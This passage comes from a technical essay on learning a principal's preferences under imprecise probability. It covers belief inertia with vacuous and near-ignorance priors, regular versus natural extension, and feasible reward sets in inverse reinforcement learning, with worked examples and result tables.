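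Learning more about the process can narrow the cautious update's conclusions but never contradict them. However, the range of conclusions is often too wide to be useful. A later rule, in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014), reduces this problem by using the ordinary update for gaps that are known to be random and considering every possible completion of the others. For instance, an assistant could use the ordinary update for answers lost in a server failure and the cautious one for questions that the principal skipped.

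People can also be vague because they are unsure, and a builder may want to keep that information. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, train classifiers on labels that are credal sets (sets of probability distributions), such as "at least 70% probability of cat". The classifier makes two predictions for each input, one trained against the least favourable distribution the label allows and the other against the most favourable. The distance between the predictions measures how imprecise the labels were. In tests on labels from annotator disagreement and other sources, the method balanced accuracy and calibration well compared with existing methods.

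Wang and Chau work on classification, but their method would carry over to comparisons between two responses. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer response A. A majority vote would record the same label as if all ten had agreed. Wang and Chau's construction uses the 70% as a lower limit, so the label becomes the range from 0.7 to 1. If this were the only comparison, training would push the cautious prediction towards 0.7 and the optimistic one towards 1, for an average of 0.85.

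This range is open on only one side. If 60% of all annotators would prefer A, a sample of ten has a 38% chance of producing seven or more votes for A, in which case the label would exclude the true 60%. Wang and Chau's theoretical guarantee assumes that every label contains the true distribution, but they acknowledge that their construction does not ensure this. A builder with few annotators per question would need to set the lower limit below the observed share.

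### Principals who cannot rank the options

"Cannot tell" can also mean that the principal sees the difference clearly but has no way to weigh it. Benavoli and colleagues represent such a principal with two utility functions. The principal prefers an option that is better on both, and finds two options incomparable when each is better on one.

They also model how this person answers when a questionnaire forces a choice. The person takes a weighted average of the two utilities, but the weight varies a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose a cake beats a salad by 1 on taste and loses by 1 on health, and the weight on taste averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The person then picks the cake about 82% of the time. A learner with a logistic or probit model would record a preference for cake and treat the other 18% of the answers as mistakes.

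Benavoli and colleagues prove that these forced choices approximately follow a probit curve, except that the amount of noise depends on the options. The cake's advantage in the weighted average is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If the cake were better by 0.2 on both taste and health, its advantage would be the same, but the person would pick it every time. A learner that assumes equal noise everywhere will therefore misjudge this person. If someone is erratic about some pairs but perfectly consistent about others with a similar average gap, this suggests they may have more than one utility function.

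Their alternative lets the principal keep more than one option. In a simulated example, each option is a number between 1 and 9, and the principal has two hidden utility functions. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, the principal keeps only 6.8, which scores higher on both utilities (9.47 against 7.25, and 3.05 against 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, the principal keeps both, because 6.8 is slightly better on the first utility (9.47 against 9.1) but much worse on the second (3.05 against 8.88). From 100 such choices among 60 options, the learner recovered both utility functions, except for changes of scale that don't affect the choices.

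This shows that the method can work under favourable conditions. The simulated person made no mistakes, and the learner assumed the same rule that generated the choices, with the correct number of utilities. Benavoli and colleagues describe how to allow for mistakes by replacing each strict comparison in the likelihood with a probit curve, which also makes the likelihood positive everywhere. A real principal might have two utilities or five, and a builder who wants to assume little would also have to treat that number as unknown.

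When a principal keeps both options, the learner can't tell from that one answer whether the gap is too small to notice or the options are incomparable. It can test this by improving one of them. Under the threshold model with a σ of 0.2, improving either option by more than 0.4 always makes the principal choose it alone. In the simulated example, option 6.8 would have to gain more than 5.83 on the second utility before the person preferred it outright.

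The learner in this example has a single prior over pairs of utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues stress that a learner can use ordinary Bayesian methods to learn that someone's preferences are incomplete. They think it is unrealistic to assume that one utility function can describe a person, but they see no inherent problem with a single prior. This is a reply to critics who say that learners need sets of probabilities because people's preferences are incomplete. It doesn't help a builder who needs a set because they can't justify any particular prior.

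### Principals who are still learning what they want

The models so far assume that the principal has a fixed reward function and knows it, even if their answers are noisy. But someone new to a streaming service might try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. The person finds out how much they enjoyed each film, but the observer sees only what they watched.

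In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' two models, the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning their average shortfall compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then simply assume that the person's latest choice is their favourite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from following this rule is at most one unit more than the limit on the person's own shortfall. They also prove that no method can reliably recover the size of the rewards. For example, someone who has settled on thrillers may watch nothing else, whether they find comedies almost as good or can't stand them.

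In the other model, the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimate of each reward, and these estimates approach the truth over time. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to e^{βR(a)}, where R(a) is the current estimate, so the person continues to choose inferior options occasionally. The observer can therefore use how often the person chooses each option to estimate the gaps between rewards. If someone watches 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns, and β is 1, the gap between thrillers and comedies is about ln 2, or 0.7, and the gap between comedies and westerns is about ln 3, or 1.1. Early experiments distort these counts, but their share of the total shrinks over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method goes to zero if the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards.

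Both results depend on the person eventually finding out what they like. Someone who enjoys their first thriller and never tries a western may have missed their favourite genre. Neither model covers that person, and their viewing history could look just like that of someone who tried everything years ago and settled on thrillers.

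## Updating on noisy feedback: why a vacuous prior learns nothing

Suppose that in the A/B case the builder chose the vacuous prior, and each answer to the learner's questions is right with probability 0.9. After every answer, the learner applies the standard update, also called *conditioning every member* of the credal set. Its probability for A will still range from 0 to 1, however many answers it collects.

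The proof is short. The vacuous prior contains every distribution, so one member gives A a probability of 1 and another gives it 0. After an answer for A, Bayes' rule takes these two members to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.9 \times 0}{0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1} = 0$$

The priors that assign probabilities of 0 and 1 have not moved, and no later answer will move them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the updating formula is continuous in the prior probability, so the priors in between still yield every value between 0 and 1.

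The same argument works for any number of reward functions and any kind of feedback. For each reward function R, the vacuous prior contains a member that is certain of R. If D is all the feedback so far, that member's updated probability for R is

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R) \times 1}{P(D \mid R) \times 1} = 1 \qquad \text{if } P(D \mid R) > 0$$

So if the feedback was possible under every reward function, the set still contains, for each reward function, a distribution that gives it probability 1. Any claim that is true under some reward functions and false under others keeps its lower probability of 0 and its upper probability of 1. Piatti and colleagues credit the general result to Walley's 1991 book, which shows that vacuous beliefs stay vacuous whatever the type and amount of data. Philosophers call the problem *belief inertia*, or stalling, and the Stanford Encyclopedia traces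 it at least to a 1980 book by Levi.

The formula needs the condition at its end because, if an answer was impossible under B, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero for the member that was certain of B. The usual convention is to drop that member, and then the learner has learned something. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the exceptions in terms of logic: a fully open claim stays fully open unless the evidence entails it or contradicts it. An answer that is wrong one time in ten neither entails nor contradicts the claim, so the claim stays fully open.

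### Members that are almost certain

No sensible person would start out certain, so the builder might remove the two members that do and keep every prior strictly between 0 and 1. The set as a whole would still learn nothing, even though each remaining member would learn. Each net answer for A (answers for A minus answers for B) multiplies a member's odds for A by nine, and with enough net answers its probability for A gets as close to 1 as anyone likes.

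| Prior probability of A | After 3 net answers for A | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | above 0.999999 | above 0.999999 |
| 0.001 | 0.42 | above 0.999999 | above 0.999999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0007 | 0.9997 | above 0.999999 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 | above 0.999999 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 7 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00001 |
| All priors between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The last row never changes because, for any number of answers, there is a prior so extreme that they barely change the probability it gives A. For example, a prior that starts A at about 8 × 10⁻²² still gives it only a 1% chance after 20 net answers in A's favor, since each answer multiplies the odds by nine and 1/99 divided by 9²⁰ is about 8 × 10⁻²². A builder who excludes no priors includes this one, even though nobody would choose it as a single prior.

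An answer leaves the whole credal set over the principal's preferences unchanged, not just its range. Each distribution the learner could hold after the answer comes from exactly one distribution before it, which we can find by dividing the odds by nine. A learner that has heard a thousand answers for A therefore holds the same set as one that has heard a thousand answers for B, and a decision rule that depends only on the set has to treat them alike. A more careful principal wouldn't help. If each answer were right with probability 0.999, it would multiply the odds by 999, and the set would still be unchanged.

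### Near-ignorance stalls too

Walley's solution, the near-ignorance prior, works when the learner directly observes what it wants to know about. Piatti and colleagues show that this prior fails when every observation comes through a channel that sometimes introduces errors.

Their main example is a medical test. A researcher tests n people and wants to know θ, the share of the population that has the disease. The test gives a false positive with probability ε₁ and a false negative with probability ε₂, both known and both greater than zero. The probability that a randomly chosen person tests positive is then

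$$P(+ \mid \theta) = (1-\varepsilon_2)\,\theta + \varepsilon_1\,(1-\theta)$$

This is nonzero for every θ, including 0. Even if a thousand people in a row test positive, the hypothesis that nobody is ill keeps a nonzero likelihood, because all thousand results could be false positives.

The theorem starts with a prior set that allows the expected value of any continuous function f of θ to lie anywhere between f's lowest and highest values. If the likelihood of the data is continuous and positive for every θ, updating leaves that range unchanged. This holds for every near-ignorance prior, including the one in the imprecise Dirichlet model. If the likelihood is positive where f is highest but not where it is lowest, the upper end of the range stays fixed but the lower end may move.

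The proof can't assume that a near-ignorance prior has a member certain that θ = 0. But for the lower expected value of θ to be 0, the set must contain members that put more and more of their weight close to 0. If the test is imperfect, the data can change the odds between "θ is close to 0" and "θ is somewhere else" only by a limited factor. With ten positive results and error rates of 10%, that factor is at most 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Some members start with odds of a trillion to one or more, with no upper limit, so they still favor θ close to 0 after the update. With a perfect test there is no limit on the factor, because a positive result is impossible if θ is 0.

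Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2007), in *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, had already stressed that the size of the error rate makes no difference as long as it isn't zero. Statisticians often leave out very small error rates because, with a single prior, a rate of one in a billion gives almost the same answers as a rate of zero. But with a near-ignorance prior, including even that rate can prevent learning. Piatti and colleagues suggest judging an error rate relative to the weakness of the prior, and by that standard no nonzero rate is small enough to ignore when the prior is near-ignorant.

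### When one kind of answer is reliable

Piatti and colleagues work out which observations allow learning under the priors of the imprecise Dirichlet model. They use an *emission matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each observation for each true state. If the table contains no zeros, the lower probability of each state next time stays at 0 and the upper probability stays at 1. The upper probability of a state falls below 1 exactly when the learner has seen an observation that is impossible in that state. The lower probability rises above 0 exactly when the learner has seen an observation that is possible only in that state.

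The example of a polite guest who wants either coffee or tea on each visit shows how lopsided this can be. When they want tea, they always ask for it, but when they want coffee, they ask for tea one time in ten because their host is having tea.

| | Wants coffee | Wants tea |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for coffee | 0.9 | 0 |
| Asks for tea | 0.1 | 1 |

The first time the guest asks for coffee, the host's lower probability that they will want coffee on the next visit rises above 0, so the host can learn that this guest likes coffee. But the host can never learn that the guest likes tea, because the guest might ask for tea whether or not they like coffee. Even if the guest asks for tea on a hundred visits in a row, the lower probability of tea is still 0 and the upper probability of coffee is still 1.

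A truthful but vague answer also changes only some of the bounds. Suppose juice is on offer too, and the guest says "something hot" only when they want coffee or tea. The answer lowers the upper probability of juice but leaves the lower probabilities of coffee and tea at 0, because it fits both.

### From medical tests to preferences

Piatti and colleagues don't discuss preferences, so applying their theorem to value learning is an extension of their work, though a direct one. They define a latent variable as one that nobody can observe, and an assistant never observes what the principal wants. It observes only what the principal says or does, which can differ from what they want because people misclick, misread the question, get tired or try to please.

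Suppose the principal repeatedly chooses between A and B, and wants A each time with an unknown probability θ. They have reported wanting A ten times out of ten. If reports were free of error, the imprecise Dirichlet model, with its constant set to 1, would give a probability of at least 10/11 that they want A next time. If each report is wrong with probability 0.01, that probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. One of the model's priors has an expected θ of 10⁻²¹, while the chance of ten mistakes in a row is 10⁻²⁰. Under that prior, ten mistakes are a better explanation of the reports than a principal who likes A, so the probability that they want A next time is still less than 1%.

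The logistic and probit models have the same effect as a fixed error rate when rewards are bounded, because their likelihoods are then always positive. Being unsure of the error rate doesn't help either, because a builder who thinks it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2% has to add distributions to the set, which can't narrow the range.

The assistant could instead try to predict the principal's reports, which it observes, rather than their preferences. Piatti and colleagues consider three versions of this approach. In the first, the learner accounts for errors in the reports. With a 10% error rate both ways, the chance of a report for A must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 whatever θ is. A learner with a near-ignorance prior over that interval also learns nothing from the reports, so it can't predict them either.

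In the second version, the learner treats the chance of a report for A as if it could be anything from 0 to 1, learns it with the imprecise Dirichlet model, and then corrects for errors in the reports. After ten reports of A, the model puts the probability of another between 10/11 and 1. The correction subtracts 0.1 from each bound and divides by 0.8, which puts the probability that the principal wants A between 1.01 and 1.125, an impossible result.

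The third version treats reports as preferences. Piatti and colleagues say that people who apply the imprecise Dirichlet model usually do this and often get useful results, though without a good theoretical justification. They leave this mismatch between theory and practice as an open problem. For a value learner, the risk depends on the kind of error. If mistakes are rare and random, requests are a fair guide to what people want. The polite guest's mistakes all go in the same direction, so an assistant that learned only to predict requests would bring the guest too much tea.

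Noisy feedback can also undo what the learner assumed at the start. Suppose the learner has the near-ignorance prior in which the principal's preferences today and tomorrow match with probability at least 0.8, and the principal gives one answer for A about today. The probability of A tomorrow still ranges from 0 to 1, but the range for a match widens from between 0.8 and 1 to between about 0.31 and 1. The new lower bound comes from the distribution in the prior that began with a probability of 0.8 for B on both days and 0.2 for A today and B tomorrow. The answer multiplies the odds of the second possibility by nine, which makes a mismatch more likely than not under that distribution. After three answers for A, the lower probability of a match is about 0.005.

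An answer for B would have widened the range by the same amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this widening *dilation* and reports that some philosophers see it as a sign of a defective theory. It defends dilation by arguing that each member of the set responds reasonably to the evidence, as the members of a committee might when new information divides them. The members do seem to respond reasonably, but that doesn't help a builder who was relying on the 0.8.

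### Whether stalling is a fault in the theory

One response is that ignorance should look exactly like this. James Joyce holds that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence, so for his coin of unknown bias, the credal set includes every probability density over the possible biases. After 500 heads and 500 tails, each member of the set has moved towards one half, but the probability of heads on the next toss still ranges over everything between 0 and 1. The learner stalls even though the observations contain no errors, because some densities concentrate so heavily near one end that a thousand tosses barely move them.

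Joyce accepts this result. In a 2010 paper he wrote, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance." He argues that learning requires some prior view of how the data should change one's mind, and someone who knows nothing about the coin has no such view.

Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that, on Joyce's own principles, this happens with almost everything, not just mystery coins. He thinks it might be tolerable if it were limited to those coins. If the credal set must contain every distribution that fits the evidence, then before any evidence arrives it must contain nearly all distributions, because accepted rules of rationality remove very few. One such rule is that someone who learns that the objective chance of rain is 0.3 should believe in rain to degree 0.3, but this doesn't restrict how likely they should think rain is before they learn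 the chance.

Learning about chances has the same problem. A person could infer from a coin's symmetrical shape that it is fair, but only if they already believe that its size and the time of day don't matter. They could trust an expert, but only if they already believe that the person is an expert. These are ordinary factual claims, so their probabilities also start out covering the full range from 0 to 1 and stay there. Vallinder concludes that someone with a vacuous prior stays at the full range for every claim that the evidence doesn't logically settle.

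One of Vallinder's examples is about preferences. His friend Jakob loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, an extraordinarily hot curry, with him a few times in the past year. A probability of 0.001 that Jakob will have phaal for dinner tonight is clearly too low and 0.9 is clearly too high, but someone who holds the strict view can't rule out either.

The argument also applies to a value learner's feedback model. A builder who chose a wide set of priors because nothing justified a single one must also justify the 0.9 in the feedback model, or the assumption that today's preference is any guide to tomorrow's. If nothing in the evidence justifies these, then by the same standard the set should include alternatives to them too.

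Joyce mentions a possible repair but doesn't endorse it, because it goes beyond the evidence. It would remove densities that rule out a whole interval of biases and those whose initial probability of heads is too close to 0 or 1. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. Suppose the initial probability of heads must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A beta distribution with parameters 375 and 3,000 passes both tests, and its initial probability of heads is 375/3,375, or 0.11. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, that probability is only 875/4,375, or 0.2. Other densities that change less in response to the tosses stay even closer to 0.1, and some stay just as close to 0.9, so the range never becomes narrower than 0.1 to 0.9.

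Vallinder then says that learning is possible if we keep only beta distributions in which neither parameter is more than m times the other. This can't be right as it stands. Limiting the ratio of the parameters is the same as limiting the initial probability of heads, so his theorem still applies. The restriction has to limit the sum of the parameters, which determines how slowly a density responds to data. If the sum can't exceed 10, the range of probabilities for heads after 500 heads and 500 tails is at most 0.495 to 0.505.

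Single priors can be stubborn too, but Vallinder argues that a believer with one prior need not choose a stubborn one, while a believer who follows Joyce has to include all of them. Any single beta prior also gets close to the truth eventually, however slowly, whereas the range of the whole set never narrows.

### Replies

Walley was not troubled by the result. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, he calls vacuous beliefs "rather trivial models" and says nobody should expect them to be very useful in practice. He advised starting close to vacuous instead. This is sound when the observations are free of error, but the theorem of Piatti and colleagues shows that it can fail when they aren't.

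Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, goes further and argues that the full range is never the right response to a lack of evidence, partly because it makes some inductive learning impossible and partly because it conflicts with plausible judgements about which of two claims is more likely. On this view the builder should start from a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. This works for the single fixed preference in the A/B case, where ten net answers for A bring the lower probability above 0.999999. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* raises the familiar objection that any such floor is arbitrary. The objection matters most to someone who thinks evidence alone should fix beliefs. A builder can calculate how many extra answers a lower floor would require, and in this case a floor of 0.0001 would require about one.

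Others would keep the wide prior and change the update. A learner could discard the priors that predicted the feedback worst, though Vallinder points out that this, too, goes beyond the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* recommends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's method, which doesn't use priors. It bases probabilities on known frequencies and uses the more precise of two frequencies when they don't conflict. If someone is about to draw from a tarot deck and learns only that 90% of the cards are Fools, their probability of drawing a Fool immediately narrows from the interval [0, 1] to exactly 0.9.

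The drawback of Kyburg's method is that the learner sometimes accepts statements that its evidence doesn't prove, such as that a large sample is roughly representative, and may have to withdraw them later. The method also breaks with Bayes' rule, so the learner can't use its current conditional probabilities alone to work out how it should bet after the next answer.

Another proposal keeps the range as it is and also measures how well the evidence supports each member. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the learner could then be much more confident in the judgement that the chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than in the judgement that it is above 0.6. Vallinder finds this proposal promising but undeveloped.

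He also offers a more modest position, which suits builders well. The evidence may permit a wide set of priors without requiring the widest one, and how far to go beyond the evidence is partly a matter of taste. A builder who takes this view can choose a set that learns. But since that set also goes beyond the evidence, they can no longer say that a single prior is wrong for doing so, only that their set goes less far.

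### A test for stalling

A builder can check for stalling before deploying anything, with real feedback or with simulated answers.

1. Choose a question the learner has to settle, such as whether the principal prefers A, and note its lower and upper probability.
2. Take several priors from the set that lie closer and closer to each end, such as 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², and update each of them on the same feedback.
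3. Compare the range before and after. Then add a still more extreme prior from the set and see whether the range opens up again.
4. List the probability that the feedback model gives to each observed answer under each reward function, and look for zeros.

Adding a prior in the third step reveals a common mistake. Software can't store infinitely many priors, so a builder might use a grid from 0.01 to 0.99. After ten net answers for A, even the lowest prior on the grid has been updated to above 0.999999. The learner works well, but only because the grid excludes every prior below 0.01. That is fine if the builder intended this assumption, but a builder who believed the prior was vacuous has misjudged what the system assumes.

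Rounding can stop learning unnoticed in the same way. Double-precision arithmetic stores 0.1³²⁴ as zero, so after 324 answers for A in a row the program treats B as impossible, although B is still possible under the feedback model. Working with logarithms of probabilities avoids this.

When the principal makes repeated choices, the extreme priors should include those that barely change with evidence as well as lopsided ones. The beta distribution with parameters 375 and 3,000 changes very little with each choice, but it doesn't look extreme if the builder checks only its initial probability of 0.11.

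If the range stays open and the list contains no zeros, collecting more answers of the same kind won't narrow it. The builder has to change the set of priors, the update rule or the kind of feedback. The range can stay open even when the list contains a zero. In Joyce's example, seeing one head rules out a coin that always lands tails, but the range stays open because the set still includes coins that almost always land tails.

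If the range narrows and the list contains a zero, the builder should repeat the test after giving every answer a one-in-a-million chance of being random. If the range is then 0 to 1 again, everything the learner learned depended on the principal never making a particular mistake.

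## Learning by ruling out reward functions

A learner with a vacuous prior can still learn from the standard update if some answers are impossible under some reward functions. Suppose the options are coffee, tea and juice, and a principal who never makes mistakes chooses tea over juice. That choice has zero probability under every reward function that ranks juice above tea, so the learner rules those functions out. Three of the six possible rankings remain, and none of them has juice as the favourite.

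The choice gives the learner no information about how to weigh those three rankings, so its new credal set contains every distribution over them. As a result, coffee and tea each still have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 of being the favourite. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) treats it as a minimal requirement on any reasonable update that a vacuous belief should become a vacuous belief about the remaining possibilities. A learner that updates this way can rule out reward functions, but it never comes to favour any of the remaining ones over another.

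### Priors that gave the answer zero probability

Deletion depends on how the learner handles priors for which Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe two rules from Walley's theory.

*Regular extension* drops every prior that gave the observation zero probability and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. For a claim E, an observation o and a credal set M, the new lower probability is

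$$\underline{R}(E \mid o) = \inf\left\{ \frac{P(E \text{ and } o)}{P(o)} \;:\; P \in M,\ P(o) > 0 \right\}$$

*Natural extension* applies Bayes' rule only if the observation's lower probability is above zero, and otherwise returns the vacuous result. After an error-free answer for A, regular extension therefore gives A a probability of exactly 1, while natural extension leaves it anywhere from 0 to 1. The imprecise Dirichlet model also needs regular extension because, as de Cooman and Zaffalon note, it would learn nothing with natural extension.

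The conclusion also depends on how the builder writes down the model. Natural extension is vacuous over all the listed possibilities that fit the observation. If the builder lists "prefers B but answers A" with probability zero, natural extension readmits that case. If the builder omits it as a contradiction, both rules imply that the principal prefers A.

*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) defends regular extension by arguing that a distribution is at least partly wrong if it gave zero probability to something that then happened. Natural extension has the advantage of adding no assumptions, because it is the most cautious update consistent with the prior, but it can be too cautious. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) gives the example of two quantities with a joint bell-curve distribution. Any exact value of the first has probability zero, yet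 learning that value should leave a bell curve for the second, not total ignorance. A builder who really believes that a certain mistake can't happen has good reason to use regular extension.

### The feasible reward set

Applied to behaviour, deletion produces something that AI researchers already study. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a reward function from what someone does. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and the *feasible reward set* contains all of them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define it for an expert who acts optimally as

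$$\{\, r : J^{*}(r) - J^{E}(r) = 0 \,\}$$

where J\*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn under the reward function r, and J^E(r) is what the expert's policy earns. A learner with a vacuous prior and an error-free feedback model ends up with every distribution over this set. The lower expected value of an action is then its smallest value under any feasible reward function, and the upper expected value is its largest, so the learner can store the feasible set and forget about probabilities.

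Suppose an assistant orders deliveries for a principal who cares about speed and cost. It assumes that an option is worth w times its speed score plus 1 − w times its savings score, for some unknown weight w between 0 and 1. If a faster option gains s points of speed and loses c points of savings, the principal prefers it exactly when ws is greater than (1 − w)c, which means when w is above c/(s + c). Each comparison therefore tests whether w is above a threshold, and the assistant can choose options that put the threshold in the middle of the remaining range. If the true weight is 0.7, five error-free answers have this effect:

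| Speed gained | Savings lost | Threshold | Principal picks | Range left for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | faster | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 | cheaper | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 5/8 | faster | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 11 | 11/16 | faster | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 9 | 23 | 23/32 | cheaper | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

The range is now 1/32 of its original width. The assistant still has no information about where w lies within it, but this matters only for choices whose threshold also falls within the range. For any other pair of options, every remaining value of w gives the same preference.

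Most of this progress comes from assuming that one weight explains every choice. If each option could have any value, learning that the principal prefers A to B and B to C would show that they prefer A to C, but nothing about D.

Now suppose the principal mistakenly picks the faster option on the second question. The assistant permanently deletes every weight below 0.75, including the true one. It then tests the thresholds 7/8, 13/16 and 25/32. The principal truthfully picks the cheaper option each time, and the range ends at 0.75 to 0.78125. This range is as narrow as the correct one, and no two answers contradict each other, so the assistant has no sign that anything went wrong.

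Asking the second question again could reveal the mistake. If the principal now picks the cheaper option, one answer requires a weight above 0.75 and the other a weight below it, so the feasible set is empty. This proves the feedback model is wrong, but it doesn't show which answer to discard. When every prior in the credal set gives the observation zero probability, regular and natural extension both return the vacuous answer, so the assistant would again know nothing about the weight.

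### Demonstrators with a declared margin of error

A builder can keep deletion and still allow for mistakes by deleting a reward function only if the observed behaviour is too bad under it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared level ε_k, an upper limit on how far their policy falls short of the best one. A reward function survives if every demonstrator stays within their limit under it:

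$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \{\, r : J^{*}(r) - J^{k}(r) \le \varepsilon_k \,\}$$

J^k(r) is the discounted average reward per step that demonstrator k earns under r. Doubling every reward would double every shortfall, so Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all situation-action pairs.

The same idea works for single choices. The principal's slip lowered their reward by 0.2, because at a weight of 0.7 the faster option gained 0.7 and lost 0.9. If the assistant tolerates losses of up to 0.4 on every answer, the five answers that included the slip leave a range from 0.65 to about 0.79. This range contains the true weight but is more than four times as wide as before. The assistant can tolerate any number of mistakes, as long as none loses more than 0.4. A slip on the last question in the table would have lowered the reward by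 0.6, so the assistant would have ruled out the true weight.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of remaining reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's declared level is smaller than that demonstrator's largest shortfall under any reward function still in the set. They also give a simpler sufficient condition. Suppose earlier demonstrators have covered 100 situation-action pairs, and the new one spends 20% of their time on other pairs. One remaining reward function gives 1/100 to each covered pair and 0 to the rest. The earlier demonstrators are perfect under this function, while the new one falls short by 0.2/100, or 0.002. Declaring a level below 0.002 for the new demonstrator therefore removes this function.

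They give two guarantees that the set shrinks toward the reward functions that make the truly optimal policy optimal. Both assume that no declared level understates a demonstrator's errors, because an understated level could rule out the true reward function. The first applies if some weighted mix of the demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy and has a low average declared level.

The second guarantee doesn't require any demonstrator to be near-optimal. Take a reward function under which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy by more than some small δ. The theorem's condition ensures that, under this reward function, some demonstrator k does worse than the truly optimal policy by more than ε_k − δ. Adding the two shortfalls puts k more than ε_k below the best policy, which contradicts k's declared level, so the learner deletes the reward function. The declared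 levels have to be nearly exact, because a loose one deletes too few reward functions. The builder therefore has to know quite precisely how far each demonstrator is from optimal.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew one portal that no other demonstrator knew. They compared the method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one reward function using a model of noisy choice. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy when the learned reward function scores both, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

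| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more impressive because no demonstrator knew more than one shortcut. The maximum-entropy method assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, and most of them walked past any given portal. Kim and colleagues also prove that this method can still have a fixed error even when the first guarantee makes the error of the feasible set arbitrarily small.

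A second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The trained model scored the optimal solution above a solution with at most one wrong tool call 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get. At this scale, the elimination method only penalises reward functions that break a demonstrator's limit and no longer strictly rules them out.

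A reward function that gives everything the same value makes every policy optimal, so no demonstrations can rule it out. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues therefore picked the feasible reward function that best separated the demonstrators from a much worse baseline policy. They acknowledge that the declared levels may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous levels and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. This is sensible, but a level found this way could be too tight, in which case the guarantees no longer hold.

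### Deleting by degrees

Lazzati and colleagues criticise the feasible set for treating every reward function outside it as equally wrong. In their example, an expert who could eat a muffin, a cake or soup eats the muffin. Two candidate reward functions give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but one gives the muffin 0.99 and the other gives it 0. The feasible set excludes both because they rate the cake above the muffin, although the first is off by only 0.01.

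They also show that the set can take a great deal of data to learn. In one example, there are many situations and two actions. Action 1 is worth the same amount θ everywhere, and action 2 is worth 0. If the expert always takes action 1, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes action 2 in even one situation, both actions must be equally good there, so θ must be 0. A learner can't tell these two cases apart without checking every situation, even though it has only one number to find. The theorem behind this example also covers suboptimal experts, and it rules out an efficient general method when there are millions of situations, which is normal for driving or conversation.

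Their alternative is to score each reward function by the expert's shortfall under it, J\*(r) − J^E(r). The two candidates score 0.01 and 1. The builder sets a threshold Δ and accepts any reward function that scores at most Δ. A threshold of 0 gives the feasible set, and a higher threshold gives a larger set. The algorithm first explores the environment. It then scores reward functions one at a time, subtracting its estimate of the expert's reward from its estimate of the best achievable reward. When rewards and transitions depend linearly on a limited number of known features, the amount of data it needs grows with the number of features instead of the number of situations.

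The estimates contain some error, so the algorithm can misjudge a reward function whose score is close to Δ. If the error is at most ε, accepting every reward function with an estimated score up to Δ + ε keeps all those whose true score is at most Δ, but can also keep some whose true score is higher. A builder who worries most about ruling out the true reward function would choose this threshold.

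A score with a cutoff still rules out reward functions, so learning is possible even from a vacuous prior. Learning would stall again if the score instead made behaviour less probable the larger its shortfall, but never impossible, because a likelihood without zeros can't rule out any reward function.

### What error-free feedback leaves open

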